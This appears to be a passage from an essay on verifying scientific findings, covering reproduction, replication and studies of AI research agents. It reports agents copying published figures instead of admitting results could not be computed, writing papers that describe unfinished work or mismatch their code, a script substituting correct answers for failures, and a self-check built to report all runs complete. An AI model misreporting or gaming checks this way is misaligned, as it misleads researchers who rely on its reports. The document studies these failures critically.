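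Suppose a paper uses one two-year cycle of NHANES to report that people with less vitamin D in their blood have more depressive symptoms. The finding could be wrong in several ways, and no single check would catch them all:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the authors' code on their data | Invented or miscopied numbers | Code that runs but does the wrong thing |
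| Write new code from the paper's description | Coding errors and undisclosed steps | A result that depends on one debatable choice |
| Reanalyse the same data in other defensible ways | Fragile choices, such as ignoring diet | A chance pattern in this sample |
| Repeat the study on new people | A chance pattern in the first sample | A bias that affects both samples |
| Run an experiment that separates rival explanations | A hidden common cause, such as poverty | Bad luck in the experiment itself |

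Rerunning and rewriting the code are both forms of reproduction. As with the stock-market anomalies, neither can show that a link arose by chance in the original data.

Repeating the analysis on the next survey cycle would expose most chance patterns, since each has only a 2.5% chance of being significant in the same direction again. But if poverty leads to both low vitamin D and depression, the link will probably appear in every cycle. A trial that gave vitamin D to randomly chosen people could show whether vitamin D itself affects depression, because poverty would not influence who received it.

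### How well agents reproduce published results

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave AI agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social science papers. The agents wrote the analysis themselves, without seeing the original code or results. Their coefficients had the same sign as the published ones in 78% to 91% of cases, depending on the system, and in over 85% for the best three. Guessing that every coefficient was positive would have matched the published sign 68% of the time. These figures leave out the roughly 18% of coefficients that the agents failed to produce. For the systems with a reported price, running the agents on one paper cost between $0.93 and $7.54.

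Many of the discrepancies came from gaps in the papers, such as the unexplained party codes, but the agents were also inconsistent. When the team repeated the exercise on 20 papers, about half the coefficients changed by a statistically significant amount between runs, though the overall grades were mostly stable.

Human reviewers had already confirmed that all 48 papers were reproducible, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would catch wrong code. It does suggest that false alarms would be common. Suppose 5% of published coefficients have the wrong sign because of a coding error, and an agent gets the right sign 91% of the time. It will disagree with about 13% of the published signs, and in about two thirds of those cases the agent will be wrong. Somebody should therefore compare the two scripts before claiming that the paper contains a mistake.

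Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues set an easier task in *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, giving the agents the original code as well as the data. Claude Code correctly answered 93.4% of 221 questions about the results of 54 papers. Codex answered 62.1% correctly, partly because it often couldn't get old code to run. For ten of the questions, the right answer was that the necessary data were missing, and both agents gave it every time.

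That changed when the team added the published paper to the folder. Claude Code's overall accuracy rose slightly, to 94.5%, but its accuracy on the ten impossible questions fell to 63.3%, and Codex's fell to 90%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that including the paper helped.

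The team also tried a prompt that asked for the defensible results closest to the published ones. With this prompt, accuracy on the impossible questions was 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. The agents had the paper in this condition too, so the prompt seems to have lowered accuracy further only for Codex. All of these percentages are imprecise because there were only ten questions, each run three times.

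Kohler and colleagues had the same problem in early versions of their system, where agents that could see the published results often copied them. An agent checking a result shouldn't see the published one until it has produced its own.

### What goes wrong in papers written by agents

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. An author of each original paper proposed the direction and set the conditions for success. An AI judge then checked the integrity of the 135 resulting papers by comparing them with their code and logs. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Many had more than one defect. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 described work that the agent had never completed.

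The check was strict, since a single defect was enough for a paper to fail. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents failed on every paper. GPT-6-Astra was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own work. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It also rated the work of OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, but it passed 12 of the 30 papers, whereas GPT-6-Astra had passed 6. The ranking of the companies therefore looks more reliable than the pass rate.

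A paper can fail an integrity check and still have a true conclusion. One paper reported training a model for 400 rounds when the logs showed 320, which may have made no difference to the result. The judge found misleading comparisons or conclusions in only 21 of the 135 papers, and use of held-out data during development in 23. Passing the check doesn't rule out a false conclusion either, because an honest paper with flawless records can still report a chance pattern.

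Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 reported results by hand and found no proper support for 53 of them, but few of the 53 were invented. Forty-seven were real numbers from the agent's files that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other 6 were not in the files, and some of these came from earlier literature. In one case, an agent credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the method it was trying to beat, the kind of error that could reverse a paper's conclusion.

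Searching the files for each number would not catch such errors, because the number does appear there. In the team's tests, a simple search accepted about nine in ten of the unsupported results. A better program also compared the words around the number with the labels in the files. When it certified a result, it was right 92% of the time, but it certified only about a third of the supported results. Treating every uncertified result as false would therefore have rejected most of the supported ones.

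### 936 studies and their referees

The largest experiment with agents that check one another ended in November 2026. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall, Markus Buehler and their colleagues let 936 agents from 35 laboratories work for twelve weeks, mostly on experiments with small language models. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that the agents produced 936 studies with code and data, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal.

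Some of the agents' habits were better than those of human researchers. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary psychology papers and 44% of registered reports. Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and other agents cited them just as often. The argument that AI will raise the share of false findings rests on the assumption that most published results are positive, which was not true in this community.

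However, the agents often misread their negative results. In 68% of 552 abstracts that reported a negative result, they treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. A reader who relied on those abstracts could wrongly abandon a good idea.

Reviews at the agents' journal cost less than 4 cents each, but the referees who read only the text were of little use. According to the journal's agent editor, such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". They spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation.

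Reading and running the code worked much better. The editor read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious flaw in each, including a script that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent saw the warning, checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

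A guest editor then wrote code to test 276 of the referees' criticisms against the studies' own data. Of these, 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones overturned a study's main conclusion. Many of the conclusions therefore failed a check that required only a script. This doesn't mean that half of the studies were wrong, because several criticisms may concern the same study and the referees had picked out what looked weak.

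*Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research by a society of AI agents was more rigorous than humans' but introduced far fewer new concepts. The claim about rigour needs some qualification, because in the comparison Maier describes, two AI models scored the papers from the text alone, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured replication process. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human ones.

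### When one check is enough

In mathematics, a check can settle a claim completely. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) reports that AI agents found new ways to arrange 604 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere without overlapping. A computer can prove that an arrangement works by checking that every sphere touches the central one and that the centres in each of the 182,106 pairs of outer spheres are at least one sphere's width apart.

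A wrong arrangement never passes the check, so the significance level in the formula for the false discovery rate is effectively zero. The rate is therefore also effectively zero, regardless of the base rate or how many arrangements the agents tried.

For longer arguments, mathematicians use proof assistants such as Lean, which check every logical step. A person still has to confirm that the statement the computer checked matches the one in the paper. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes a gap between the two in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication. Checking a proof also doesn't explain it. Torres reports that mathematicians have started a project to extract a readable argument from a computer-checked proof that nobody yet understands.

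The natural sciences rarely offer such a test. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) contrast proof assistants, which check a proof in seconds, with the search for new materials. A quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only an indirect sign of whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and the result needs interpretation. If the attempt fails, the material may be impossible to make, or the chemist may have used the wrong temperature.

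### Trying to break a claim

Fa and Culjak contrast data analysis with software development to argue that faster analysis alone won't produce reliable science. A coding agent can run its program and see whether it passes its tests. Failed tests expose errors, so repeated attempts tend to lead towards a working program. An agent that analyses a fixed dataset gets no such correction. Choosing different variables or a different model gives it another plausible explanation, but a significant p-value doesn't show that the explanation is right.

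They conclude that researchers should treat an agent's findings in the empirical sciences as hypotheses until experiments confirm them. Observational studies would still have a place, but each should include the best attempt to disprove its claim. Journals would require a package of code and data that anyone can run, and reviewers would have their own agents try to disprove the main claim. Bao and colleagues found that AI models don't propose null hypotheses on their own, so someone has to ask for these attempts.

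The same argument also gives the main reason for optimism. Researchers used to skip such checks because they took time away from the next paper. If an agent can produce an analysis with very little time or money, it can also try to refute that analysis just as easily, and researchers have less excuse for leaving this step out.

The starting scenario has 125 findings, 80 true and 45 false. Suppose a reviewer's agent reruns each finding in 100 closely related ways, with a correlation of 0.9 between the t-statistics, and the journal rejects any finding that loses significance even once. About 52 true findings and 4 false ones pass, so the false share falls from 36% to about 7%, but the journal also rejects about 28 real effects. This test works much like raising the t-statistic hurdle to a little under 3, because it requires stronger evidence from the same data.

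Authors can use the same agents. An author who privately runs this attack on 1,000 false hypotheses will find about four that survive, and can submit those. Easy refutation offsets easy production of false findings only if authors can't use it to choose what they submit, or if the final test uses data they haven't seen.

An agent told to refute a claim can also manipulate the analysis to get a null result, for example by cutting the sample until nothing is significant. Or it can report a null result that is too imprecise to mean much, as in Fa and Culjak's vitamin D experiment. An attempted refutation should count against a claim only if it is precise enough to exclude the original estimate.

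Even a fair attempt to refute a finding with existing data can't replace an experiment. Fa and Culjak note that POPPER, the system that combines e-values from a series of tests, has so far used only existing databases. They expect this limitation to be temporary, because agents with access to automated laboratories will be able to design and run experiments. That could help a great deal in chemistry, but it would help much less with a tutoring trial, which still takes a school year.

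### Can checking keep pace?

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that multi-agent systems could increase science's capacity to verify claims as well as generate them if institutions are redesigned. This is realistic for reproduction. At $7.54 per paper, the highest price in the experiment on 48 papers, reproducing 12,500 papers would cost less than $100,000. Journals would need to require authors to supply data and code, and the checking agents would have to run the analysis instead of judging the prose.

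The checkers must also make different mistakes from the authors. Two checkers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that agents can reproduce shared systematic errors, and Maier reports that many of the 936 agents had the same blind spots because they ran on the same families of models.

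Self-checking is especially weak. In one *Into the Unknown* project, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to check that everything had run, but based it on the same schedule, so the program reported that all 41 runs were complete. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 projects and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. A checker should start from the original plan or the raw data, and preferably use a different model.

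People also need time to deal with the results of the checks. Gusev and Bernal Neira (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026) set groups of agents to work on optimisation theory and several areas of physical science. Within weeks the agents had produced more notes, drafts and formal proofs than the two researchers could review, and they estimate that a full review would take months. Automated checks can shorten the review only if they raise few false alarms and somebody has the authority to correct or withdraw the work.

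Replication is the hardest check to scale because it needs new data. A field could probably replicate only the findings that people intend to use, for instance to choose a treatment or buy an app for every school in a district. Even then, doctors and school officials would have to wait for the replications, and somebody would have to pay for them.
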